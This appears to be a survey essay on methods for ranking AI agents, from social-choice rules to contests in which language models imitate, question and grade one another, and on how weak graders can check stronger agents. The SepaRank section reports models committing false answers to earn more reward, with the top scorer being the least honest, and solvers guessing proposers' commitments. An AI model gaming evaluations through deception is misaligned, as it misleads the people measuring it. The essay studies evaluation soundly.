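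Nash averaging can also weight tests. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a mixture of agents and the other chooses the tests that are hardest for that mixture. Listing a benchmark twice doesn't affect the result, as it would with an ordinary average. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied for first with the best programs. They suggest that programs had appeared better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. However, agents with positive weight always tie under this method, so the result doesn't show that humans and programs were equally good.

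*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may assess agents on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available. Nash averaging also gives evaluators no way to put more weight on important tasks. For example, a hospital that cares twice as much about diagnosis as scheduling can't express this by counting the diagnosis test twice. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to disagree with its weights.

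### Evaluations as elections

Evaluators can also treat tests or graders as voters that rank the agents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the example of 57 Atari games, each of which ranks the agents by their average scores in that game. This avoids comparing points across games.

As in an election, combining graders' rankings by majority vote can produce a cycle even if each grader's own ranking is consistent. Suppose one grader ranks three agents A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three graders then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

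The Kemeny–Young method chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. In the earlier example of five votes on agents X, Y and Z, Elo rated X and Z equally even though Z was the Condorcet winner, meaning it beat each of the others head-to-head. The five votes contain 15 pairwise judgments. The ranking Z, X, Y contradicts five of them and X, Z, Y contradicts six, so Kemeny–Young puts Z first. The method always ranks a Condorcet winner first when one exists.

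Finding the best ranking is very slow when there are many agents, since 20 agents can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways. Lanctot and colleagues propose a faster approximation called Soft Condorcet Optimization. It gives each agent a rating and replaces the count of contradictions with a smooth function of the ratings, which a computer can reduce step by step. Across 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, the resulting order differed from the best one on at most 4.3% of pairs on average. They also tested the method on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. It came closer than Elo or the voting methods to the best ranking for games they had held back.

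Kemeny–Young doesn't solve the problem of copies, because adding a copy of A also favours C under this method. If each pair among the original A, B and C plays 100 games, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict 130 results, so they tie. When A's copy joins, the best rankings put C first, A and its copy next, and B last. These contradict 240 results, while every other ranking contradicts at least 280.

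### Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras first proposed in the 1960s, produce a mixture of agents instead of a ranking. The mixture wins at least half the time, on average, against any agent or other mixture. The calculation is the same as for Nash averaging, except that the payoff is the share of wins minus the share of losses instead of the log-odds. A Condorcet winner gets all the weight, and a copy of an agent only shares that agent's weight. The agents that can receive positive weight form a top tier.

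The weights don't measure how well each agent performs overall. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. A has the highest average win rate, at 65%, but the lottery gives C two thirds of the weight and A and B one sixth each. C's large weight offsets A's large advantage over B, because C is the only agent that beats A. Nash averaging gives C about 73% of the weight here because it uses log-odds, which exaggerate lopsided results.

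Khalaf and colleagues show that the lottery depends heavily on who votes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both of its rivals, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 1 beats model 2, which beats model 3, which beats model 1. All the margins are equal. With these preferences fixed, model 1 gets all the weight if slightly more than half of the voters are English speakers, but model 3 gets nearly half of it if slightly fewer than half are.

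One proposal is a robust lottery, which maximises the worst average result over a range of possible voter populations. A test on votes from LMArena divided users by the language of their prompts. The ordinary lottery gave all the weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a robust lottery divided it among four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4). The robust lottery improved results for the group it served worst and modestly worsened them for the groups it served best.

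Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the weight in the pooled data, so it must have won or tied against every other model, and the votes contained no cycle at the top. The more serious problem was that groups ranked the models differently. For example, users who wrote in languages other than English tended to prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, which was stronger overall. A single ranking of the pooled votes would hide that these two agents are incomparable.

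### Different winners in different contexts

A robust lottery uses the same mixture for everyone. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) instead look for a separate set of winners in each context, which may be a prompt, a task or a group of users. Their method, NashEval, has to work with incomplete data because a voter usually compares only a few agents on any one prompt.

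NashEval estimates how each pair of agents would compare in a given context, correcting for errors in predicting votes and for which comparisons the voters saw. It then trains a model to turn a context directly into a mixture of agents. Training penalises a mixture according to how much the best opponent could gain against it. A second penalty ensures that each context has only one solution and prevents sudden jumps between mixtures.

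Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, using preferences from three graders who each had a consistent ranking. They measured the best opponent's share of wins minus its share of losses. This was 0.380 against NashEval, 0.395 against the best Bradley–Terry model that allowed for context, and 0.423 against an ordinary maximal lottery. A mixture that no opponent could beat would score 0, so NashEval improved only slightly on the alternatives.

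It also identified the right winners poorly, scoring 0.300 out of 1 for accuracy. Ma and colleagues write that direct comparisons favoured NashEval over every competitor, but in their results a simple Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead of it on the language models. NashEval's gains were larger in a simulated driving task with five agents, where the best opponent's advantage was 0.066 against NashEval and 0.099 against the best Bradley–Terry model.

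### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, asks whether an election could produce a transitive ranking of all possible agents. The voters are an infinite list of environments, and each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. To decide the outcome, Alexander needs a rule that says which sets of environments are large enough to win, which we can call winning blocs. The rule must meet four conditions:

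- The empty set isn't a winning bloc.
- Adding environments to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set or all the remaining environments form a winning bloc.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

A rule that meets these conditions is an ultrafilter. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains that transitivity requires the last condition. If one bloc prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, only the voters in both blocs are certain to prefer A to C. Majority voting breaks this condition. Among the three graders whose verdicts formed a cycle, only the one with the order A, B, C belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C, and the other two outvote that grader on A against C.

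The resulting comparison is transitive, and it always ranks one agent above the other or ties them. Each pair's ranking depends only on those two agents' own results, so adding copies or other agents can't change it.

With a finite number of voters, however, the conditions always create a dictator, a single voter whose preference decides every comparison. Suppose the smallest winning bloc had at least two members. For any one of them, either that member alone is a winning bloc or all the other voters together are. In the second case, the rest of the original bloc is also a winning bloc, because it is the overlap of two winning blocs. Both cases give a smaller winning bloc, which is a contradiction, so the smallest bloc has only one member. This is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, and it means that with finitely many tests, the rule ranks agents by their results on a single test.

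An infinite list of environments allows ultrafilters without a dictator, but nobody can write one down. The hyperreal measures of growth rates had the same problem. Even if someone could write down such an ultrafilter, no finite set of environments would be a winning bloc, so an evaluator could run a million tests without learning anything about which agent ranks higher.

The ranking can also depend on the choice of ultrafilter. If A does better in the even-numbered environments and B in the odd-numbered ones, some ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher, even though the two agents are incomparable in the ordinary sense.

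Some of the resulting rankings are hard to accept as comparisons of capability. Suppose A is good at mathematics and B at languages, and a third agent behaves like A in environments that open with a mathematical question and like B in all others. Alexander proves that the third agent must rank level with A or with B, so it never ranks above both, even if it always chooses the right specialist. The size of a win doesn't affect the ranking. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 doesn't change the task. He values the comparison because it is simple enough to prove theorems about, but considers Elo far more practical.

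### What each result claims

These methods return different kinds of answer, and each gives up part of what people usually mean by a scale of capability.

| Method | What it returns | What the result doesn't claim |
|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional Elo | A rating and a position for each agent | That the agent with the higher rating will win |
| Nash averaging | A mixture, and a rating against it | That ratings predict contests between two lower-ranked agents |
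| Soft Condorcet Optimization | A line | That gaps between ratings predict win rates |
| Maximal lotteries | A mixture, whose members form a top tier | That an agent with more weight is more capable |
| NashEval | A mixture and a top tier for each context | That any agent is best overall |
| Ultrafilter comparison | A line, possibly with ties | That finite test results can establish the order |

Someone choosing a product may need only a top tier or a winner for a particular task. But a regulator who wants to restrict every system above some level of capability needs a cutoff, and a mixture can't provide one.

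### How common are cycles?

The choice of ranking method matters less if cycles are rare. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines a measure of how well a contest orders its players, called strict total grading. It is the proportion of three-agent groups whose head-to-head results fit a strict order, with no ties, averaged over the roles the agents can play and the other agents present. Three equal agents score zero, as a cycle does, so a companion measure, partial grading, allows ties. If both measures are high, a rating should agree well with the results.

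Copies affect these measures too. A, B and C alone score zero on partial grading because they form a cycle. Adding a copy of A creates four groups of three. The two groups that contain both A and its copy can be ordered with a tie, so the score rises to one half. Chance also affects the estimates, since equally good agents often appear to form cycles.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) finds a pattern common to "Games of Skill", a class of games people play that includes chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II. Such a game has the shape of a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. Height represents the strength of a strategy, and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of similar strength. There are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many ways to be moderately good, and these can beat one another in very long cycles.

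The cycles are among possible strategies, including many that nobody would use, so they don't show that actual players often form cycles. If AI systems follow the same pattern, a single scale should work well for comparing strong agents with weak ones, and cycles should mostly involve agents of similar, middling strength.

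## What order appears when AI systems test one another?

When language models test one another, the resulting rankings broadly match ordinary leaderboards, but the order among the top models is less stable. Each model both examines and answers, and the best model in one role is often not the best in the other.

### Scoring an imitation

In the Generalized Turing Test, the imitation game that Mitropolsky and colleagues devised, agent B has to work out whether its partner is a copy of B or agent A imitating B. Two rates determine the result. Let $q_B$ be the probability that B accepts a genuine copy of itself, and $f_{A,B}$ the probability that it accepts A's imitation. B's advantage over guessing is

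$$d(A,B) = \tfrac12\,(q_B - f_{A,B}),$$

and A counts as at least as good as B if this advantage is no larger than the tolerance $\epsilon$. If B accepts 90% of its copies and 60% of A's imitations, its advantage is 0.15, so it identifies its partner correctly 65% of the time.

The advantage is also zero if B accepts everyone or rejects everyone, so every other agent then counts as at least as good as B, even if its imitation is poor.

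Two agents may also each fail to imitate the other. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 39 of 40 copies of itself but only 18 of 40 imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini accepted 38 of 40 copies of itself and 17 of 40 imitations by Opus. Both examiners had an advantage of 0.26, so the two models are incomparable at any smaller tolerance. This contradicts an earlier post about the idea, *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), which claimed that any two agents are comparable, so transitivity would be enough to sort all agents into layers.

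### When is the relation transitive?

Even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may still fail when C is the examiner. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that A can imitate C under these conditions:

- When B examines a partner, with probability at least $\zeta$ it tells the partner to imitate C and then carries on as if it were C itself.
- B's behaviour when it examines as C differs from C's own by at most $\gamma$.
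- With probability at least $1-\delta$, A is no easier to catch when told simply to imitate C than when told to imitate B imitating C.
- In conversations where B doesn't pose as C, it does at least as well as guessing.

If B's advantage against A is at most $\alpha$ and C's advantage against B is at most $\beta$, then C's advantage against A is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\zeta} + \beta + \gamma + \delta.$$

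The proof starts from the conversations in which B poses as C. These may be only a fraction $\zeta$ of the total, but B's advantage in them can be at most $\alpha/\zeta$, because otherwise its overall advantage would exceed $\alpha$. A must therefore imitate C about as well as B does when B is the examiner. Replacing B with the real C as examiner adds an error of $\gamma$, and comparing A with the real C instead of B's imitation adds $\beta$. The last term accounts for the difference between imitating C directly and imitating B imitating C.

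These conditions are hard to meet. If B poses as C in a tenth of its conversations, the theorem guarantees a final tolerance of 0.1 when $\alpha$ is at most 0.0025 and the other three errors are at most 0.025 each. B must then identify A correctly at most 50.25% of the time. Measuring an advantage to within 0.0025 could take about 77,000 conversations with imitators and as many with genuine copies. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current models meet the conditions, since nobody designed or trained them to examine this way.

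A separate examiner, D, makes transitivity easier to prove, but D must ask nearly the same questions whichever agent is the target. If D uses its questions for C with probability $\zeta$ when the target is B, the final tolerance is

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac1\zeta - 1\right) + \frac{\alpha}{\zeta} + \beta.$$

The first term adds only 0.005 when $\zeta = 0.99$, but it adds 0.5 when $\zeta = 0.5$. In the second case the guarantee rules nothing out, because no examiner can have an advantage above 0.5. An examiner that tailors its questions to the target therefore loses the guarantee.

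### Nine models imitate one another

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 conversations among nine language models available in April 2026. Each estimate of an examiner's advantage comes from 50 to 80 conversations, half of them with genuine copies. A model's fooling score is the average rate at which the other models accept its imitations. Its distinguishing score is the share of partners it identifies correctly, and its overall score is the average of the two. The last column below gives each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks.

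| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Overall | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
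| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

The overall order matches the benchmark order except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, even though the game has no set of questions or answer key. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.97.

The models' rankings in the two roles are much less similar, with a rank correlation of 0.48. GPT-5.4 ranks first at fooling and sixth at distinguishing, while Gemini ranks first at distinguishing and fourth at fooling. Neither model is better in both roles, so Gemini's overall lead depends on giving the roles equal weight.

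GPT-5.4 and Ministral both had distinguishing scores close to chance because each gave nearly every partner the same verdict. GPT-5.4 rejected 36 of Gemini's 38 imitations and 39 of Opus's 40, but it also accepted only 7 of 39 genuine copies of itself. Ministral accepted almost every partner, including all 25 of its own copies.

The format also slightly raises GPT-5.4's fooling score. GPT-5.4 was an exceptionally strict examiner, and every model except GPT-5.4 itself had to fool it. On the seven examiners that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini had to fool, their acceptance rates were about 94% and 82%, which narrows the gap between them from 18 points to 11.

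### How much of the intransitivity is chance?

At zero tolerance, just under 60% of the chains in these results were transitive, meaning that when agent A was at least as good as B and B was at least as good as C, A was also at least as good as C. The transitive share approaches 100% as the tolerance rises towards one half, but only because every agent then counts as at least as good as every other.

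Chance could explain most of the failures. Suppose every imitation were perfect, so that all true advantages were zero and the relation was transitive. With 25 imitations and 25 genuine copies per comparison, an imitator's acceptance rate would often fall slightly below the genuine rate by luck, and at zero tolerance a difference of one conversation is enough to fail. These errors are partly correlated, because C's comparisons with A and B use the same estimate of how often C accepts its own copies. Allowing for this, chance alone would break about 30% of chains if examiners accepted half of their partners and about 26% if they accepted 96%, compared with slightly more than 40% in the data.

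The calculation gives the same answer when the agents are perfectly ordered, with each one flawlessly imitating every agent below it and easily caught by every agent above it. Nine indistinguishable agents would also produce a figure close to 60%, so the figure is weak evidence either for or against an underlying order.

At least one failure looks genuine. At a tolerance of 0.15, Gemini is at least as good as GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4's advantage over Gemini is only 0.06. GPT-5.4 is in turn at least as good as Opus, whose advantage over GPT-5.4 is slightly below zero. But Opus has an advantage of 0.26 over Gemini, with a margin of error of about 0.08. The chain fails because GPT-5.4 is a strict examiner. It accepted only 2 of Gemini's 38 imitations, but it also accepted so few of its own copies that Gemini still counts as its equal.

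### Ability, style and inside knowledge

An examiner can recognise a partner by its ability or its manner. Mitropolsky and colleagues classified the examiners' messages in 2,817 conversations. In 62.6% of these, the examiner asked at least one substantive question, on a subject such as mathematics, science or coding. In 88.5% it probed for identity, style or similar clues, and in just 7.2% it asked only substantive questions.

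In a follow-up experiment, examiners were told to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. The share of Gemini's imitations that Opus caught fell from 55% to 4%, and its rate against Qwen, a far weaker model, fell from 96% to 28%. Telling Opus to ask the hardest questions it could verify raised these rates to 20% and 60%. Results for other pairs changed much less, and Gemini as examiner still caught 22 of Qwen's 25 imitations without relying on style. Opus, at least, had relied on style for much of its success, so its high distinguishing score doesn't only measure how well it tests ability.

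An imitator may also fail because it doesn't know enough about its target. In the extreme case, an examiner could ask for a password that only its own copies know. A variant of the test therefore lets the imitator talk to a copy of the target first. This made Gemini's imitation of Opus almost impossible to detect but made some other imitations worse, with Ministral's fooling score falling from 0.380 to 0.188. In the transcripts that Mitropolsky and colleagues inspected, some imitators had turned what they learned into a caricature.

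The length of the conversation also matters. In its games against Gemini, Opus identified its partner correctly 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. But Ministral accepted nearly all of Gemini's imitations, however long the conversation lasted.

### One examiner for everyone

Mitropolsky and colleagues also tried four models as fixed examiners, with ten conversations for each combination. Opus separated the other models best, and its order agreed with the main experiment's at every tolerance. The two weaker examiners, DeepSeek and Qwen, produced no hierarchy at any tolerance above zero.

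Gemini also produced a hierarchy, but its verdicts are hard to interpret as a ranking of imitators. It accepted none of the imitations by three of the models and about 3% of those by the fourth. With $f$ so close to zero, its advantage depends almost entirely on how readily it recognises genuine copies of the target. The advantage therefore shows very little about the imitator, just as it would if Gemini had accepted every imitation.

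The order of the imitators also changed with the examiner. Opus came first when DeepSeek or Gemini was the examiner, and last when Qwen was. These differences may be noise, because each fooling score comes from only about 30 conversations.

### Questions that are hard for the wrong reason

Models can test each other by setting questions instead of imitating each other. This creates a different problem, because a question can defeat every solver without showing that its author is capable. If the author asks for private information, such as a password or a number it has secretly chosen, a solver can only guess.

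A trapdoor question gives the solver all the information it needs, but its answer is much easier to create than to find. For example, multiplying 1,009 by 2,003 to get 2,021,027 takes less work than recovering the two factors from the product. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result. Requiring the question's author to supply the answer doesn't rule out such questions, because the author chose the primes.

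A cryptographic hash works similarly, turning a text into a short code that is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. An author who publishes the hash of a long random text and asks for the text can defeat far more capable solvers.

### SepaRank

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, look for a contest that discourages private-information questions and doesn't need a judge. In their contest, SepaRank, a proposer writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Each of several solvers then reports a probability that the committed answer is yes. If solver $i$ reports $p_i$ and the committed answer is $c$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), the solver's loss is $(p_i - c)^2$. The proposer's reward is the variance of the solvers' reports, so the reward is higher when the solvers disagree more.

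If three solvers report 0.9 and two report 0.1, the proposer earns 0.154. If all five report 0.5, it earns nothing. This is meant to make private-information questions worthless to the proposer, because solvers who know they can only guess should all report 0.5.

This argument assumes that more intelligent agents are at least as well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. But anyone proposing a single scale of capability would have to show, among other things, that calibration rises with other abilities. Suppose two models are equally good at mathematics, but one is overconfident when it guesses. Asked about a secret number, that model will report an extreme probability, which rewards the proposer even though the question tested no mathematics. Results at the bottom of the range give the assumption some support. GPT-4o-mini was confidently wrong so often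 that its average loss was 0.388, when always reporting 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.25.

The trial involved 11 models and ten games of 20 rounds each, with five solvers per question and reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. In one version, proposers wrote programs and committed to an output, and in the other they wrote questions in plain English. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came first and second in both, and GPT-4o-mini came last. SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average benchmark score, 0.91 with a graduate-level science benchmark and 0.61 with GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. With at most 11 models, a correlation of 0.61 is barely distinguishable from zero, but 0.94 is strong even for so small a sample.

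SepaRank rewards proposers for misleading solvers. In the version with programs, 87% of commitments matched the program's real output, but false commitments received 2.4 times the reward of true ones. A solver that works out the program correctly will disagree with one that assumes a trick, which creates variance that benefits the proposer. GPT-5.5, the highest scorer, was also the least honest proposer. This makes the 2.4 figure hard to interpret, because a strong proposer might score higher whatever it commits to. Still, the rule puts a model that always commits honestly at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability.

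Another experiment let models reason at length and see who had written each question. One proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". In response, Qwen 3.7-Max reported a probability of 0.5 on that proposer's later question, which limited its possible loss. Another proposer had repeatedly asked whether the year was 2025, and once whether it was 2026, committing to "yes" each time. Based on this pattern, Kimi K2.7 reported a probability of 1 for that proposer's question about the year, regardless of the true answer. Solvers that do this are predicting which answer a proposer will commit to, as in matching pennies, rather than answering its question.

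### Puzzles that a program can check

Contest designers can avoid false answers by using questions that a computer can check. In 2025, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown presented SKATE, a tournament in which six language models wrote short programs and challenged one another to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so a weak model can set a question it couldn't answer itself. Gould and colleagues claim that weaker models scored stronger ones consistently. They also found that models tended to write questions that suited their own abilities.

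In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) have one model propose a puzzle for another to solve. Each puzzle is a small program that accepts or rejects an answer, and the proposer must supply an answer that its program accepts. If it can't, its opponent gets a point. If it can but the opponent fails to find an accepted answer, the proposer gets the point. If both succeed, the round is a draw. Both models see the results of earlier rounds and can adjust their puzzles. Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds, and Henniger and Poesia fitted Elo ratings to the results.

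The ratings were highly repeatable. Rankings from the experiment's three complete tournaments correlated with one another at about 0.95. They also correlated with benchmark scores, from 0.69 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, to 0.84 for ARC-AGI. But repeatability doesn't rule out cycles, because the same cycle could appear in every tournament and Elo would still rank the models in a single order.

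Four of the results show how much the rating depends on the rules.

| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer | Own puzzles answered wrongly | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% | 1746 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% | 1445 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1000 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 9.5% | 66.4% | 739 |

GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort was better than Haiku at both solving puzzles and setting ones that opponents couldn't solve, but its rating was 261 points lower. It lost points by repeatedly setting puzzles it couldn't solve itself. Haiku lost few points this way because it set easy puzzles that nearly every system solved. Judging which puzzles it can solve is a real ability for a system to have, but another contest could reasonably give it less weight.

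GPT-5.4's 301-point lead over GPT-5.5 also came mainly from setting puzzles, since both models solved almost everything. Henniger and Poesia take such gaps as evidence that their contest separates leading models better than existing benchmarks do. Yet GPT-5.5 did better on four of the five benchmarks in their comparison. GPT-5.4's lead may partly reflect trapdoors, because 48% of its puzzles involved hashing. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography. In one of GPT-5.4's puzzles, a few harmless-looking lines of code required the solver to find a factor of a large number, and the intended answer was the prime $2^{127}-1$.

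In a further test, a fresh copy of each proposer tried to solve its puzzles without its notes, which lets us estimate how many puzzles relied on secrets. The fresh copy of GPT-5.4 solved 332 (77%) of the 431 valid puzzles that had defeated opponents, and the fresh copy of GPT-5.5 solved 254 of 273 (93%). Most of the successful puzzles therefore didn't depend on information that existed only in the notes. The test isn't conclusive, because a fresh copy might guess a secret by sharing the original's habits, much as a copy would know the password in the imitation game.

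A model that sets a trapdoor puzzle must still calculate correctly. DeepSeek V3.2 lost one round because of a mistake in its own miniature encryption puzzle, and GPT-5.5 lost another after getting one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant. A memorised answer may also not stay private, because the opponent may know it too. GPT-5.5 built a puzzle around a number from the first block of Bitcoin transactions, and Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the number.

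### Setting problems and solving them

A short program can't check the answer to every question. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve all the others'. When any solver disagreed with the model that wrote the problem, a judge checked whether the problem had a single clear answer and which proposed answer was right. This check removed 11 of the 570 problems. If the writer's answer was wrong, the problem could still count, but it could raise the writer's rating only by a limited amount.

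The judge, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant. Xu and colleagues reran the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The two judges agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases, and on the right answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. This is reassuring, although two judges can make the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues used a Rasch model to estimate solvers' abilities and problems' difficulties, and rated each model as an author by the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, at 2268 to Gemini's 2214, but Gemini was the better author, at 1624 to 1473. The overall rating weights both roles equally and puts Gemini first, though its lead is within the margin of error. Gemini would stay ahead as long as authoring counted for more than about 26% of the total.

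Larger reversals between the solver and author rankings occur among lower-ranked models. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as an author, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranked last as a solver and eighth as an author.

| Contest | Models | Best at answering | Best at examining | Rank correlation between roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Turing Test | 9 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 |
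| MathDuels | 19 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 |
| The Token Games | 18 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.81 |

The correlations are all positive, so models that are better at answering also tend to be better at examining, just as models that score well on one ordinary benchmark tend to score well on others. The contests tested different sets of models, so a higher correlation in one doesn't necessarily mean that its two roles draw on more similar abilities. The Token Games included some very weak models, such as GPT-4o, which would raise its correlation.

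Author ratings also depend on how the evaluator asks for problems. Xu and colleagues gave the four strongest authors three sets of instructions. When an author wrote a problem in one step, solvers got it wrong 5.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 9.5% when the author first wrote its own instructions for creating a hard problem, and to 25.0% when it also revised the problem to make it harder. Letting solvers run code reduced the last figure only to 21.1%, so lengthy calculation doesn't explain most of the added difficulty. Even with the full procedure, 39% of the problems in the main contest didn't separate the solvers, because every solver got them right.

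## Can a weak grader tell stronger agents apart in principle?

In The Token Games, a short program checked whether each answer was right, although it could not have found the answer itself. A grader can therefore be much weaker than the agents it grades and still be reliable. How much weaker it can be depends on its task.

### Predicting, producing and checking

A weak grader can't predict a stronger agent's answers in detail, though it may correctly predict that the agent will win. Someone who could predict every move of a chess champion, for example, could play those moves and be as good as the champion. Similarly, the predictor in Hibbard's game needs more computing time than an evader it simulates.

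The grader could also produce its own answer and compare it with the agent's. This limits the test to questions the grader can answer, so every agent that can answer all of them gets full marks. If a question has several right answers, the grader may reject some of them.

Checking an answer can take far less computation than producing it. Suppose an agent claims that multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. If each has 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications. In Rūsiņš Freivalds's check, the grader draws a random list $r$ of 1,000 zeros and ones, calculates $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and rejects $C$ if they differ. This takes about three million multiplications.

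A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, the table of errors $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry $d_{ij}$, and the grader misses the mistake only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. With those terms fixed, $r_j = 0$ and $r_j = 1$ give different totals, so at most one is zero. The grader therefore misses the mistake at most half the time. After ten independent checks, the chance of missing it is at most $1/2^{10}$, which is below 0.1%.

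This bound is the same for every agent, however able or dishonest, as long as the agent commits to $C$ before the grader draws the lists. An agent that knew the ten lists in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes all ten checks.

The grader can also rank agents this way. It can give them larger and larger matrices to multiply and record the largest product each agent gets right within a minute, even if the grader couldn't multiply matrices of that size in the same time.

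### Interactive proofs

Some true claims have no short answer to check. For example, a full strategy for winning a board game may be too long to write down. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power before reaching a verdict. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) gives two conditions for such a proof. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness).

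In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to it, and a prover claims that they have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

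Mathematical versions can handle enormous calculations. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial $f$ in 100 variables adds up to $S$ over all ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. The sum has $2^{100}$ terms, so the verifier can't add them up. The two parties calculate with remainders after division by a large prime $q$ and proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $g$ in the first variable alone, which it claims is the sum of $f$ over all the other variables. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = S$.
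2. The verifier picks a random number $r$ from the $q$ possibilities. The prover must now show that the remaining sum, with the first variable set to $r$, equals $g(r)$.
3. They repeat this for each variable in turn. At the end, every variable has a value, and the verifier calculates $f$ once for itself.

If $S$ is wrong, a $g$ that passes the check in step 1 must differ from the true polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most $m$ agree at no more than $m$ points, so the next claim is also false unless the verifier picks one of those points. With degree 10, 100 rounds and $q$ near $2^{61}$, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below $10^{-15}$.

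Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, showed that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

These proofs certify that a claim is correct, but they don't rank the provers. Two provers that both convince the verifier tie, even if one could also prove much harder claims, so success on a hard problem sets only a lower limit on what an agent can do. Failure doesn't set an upper limit, because the claim may be false, or the prover may lack the ability or be failing on purpose.

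### What debate can decide

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Its central theorem replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. By itself, the algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If it checks one proposed answer, it can handle problems in NP, whose answers are quick to verify. If it judges a debate of polynomial length between optimal players, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, including who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

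Debate lets a weak judge settle a large disagreement by narrowing it to a small one. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in 7, and the other disputes it. The first debater states the result halfway through. If the second disputes that result, they argue about the first half, and otherwise about the second half. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a problem of size $n$ that efficient debate can decide, the judge needs about $\log n$ queries to the transcript, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of queries.

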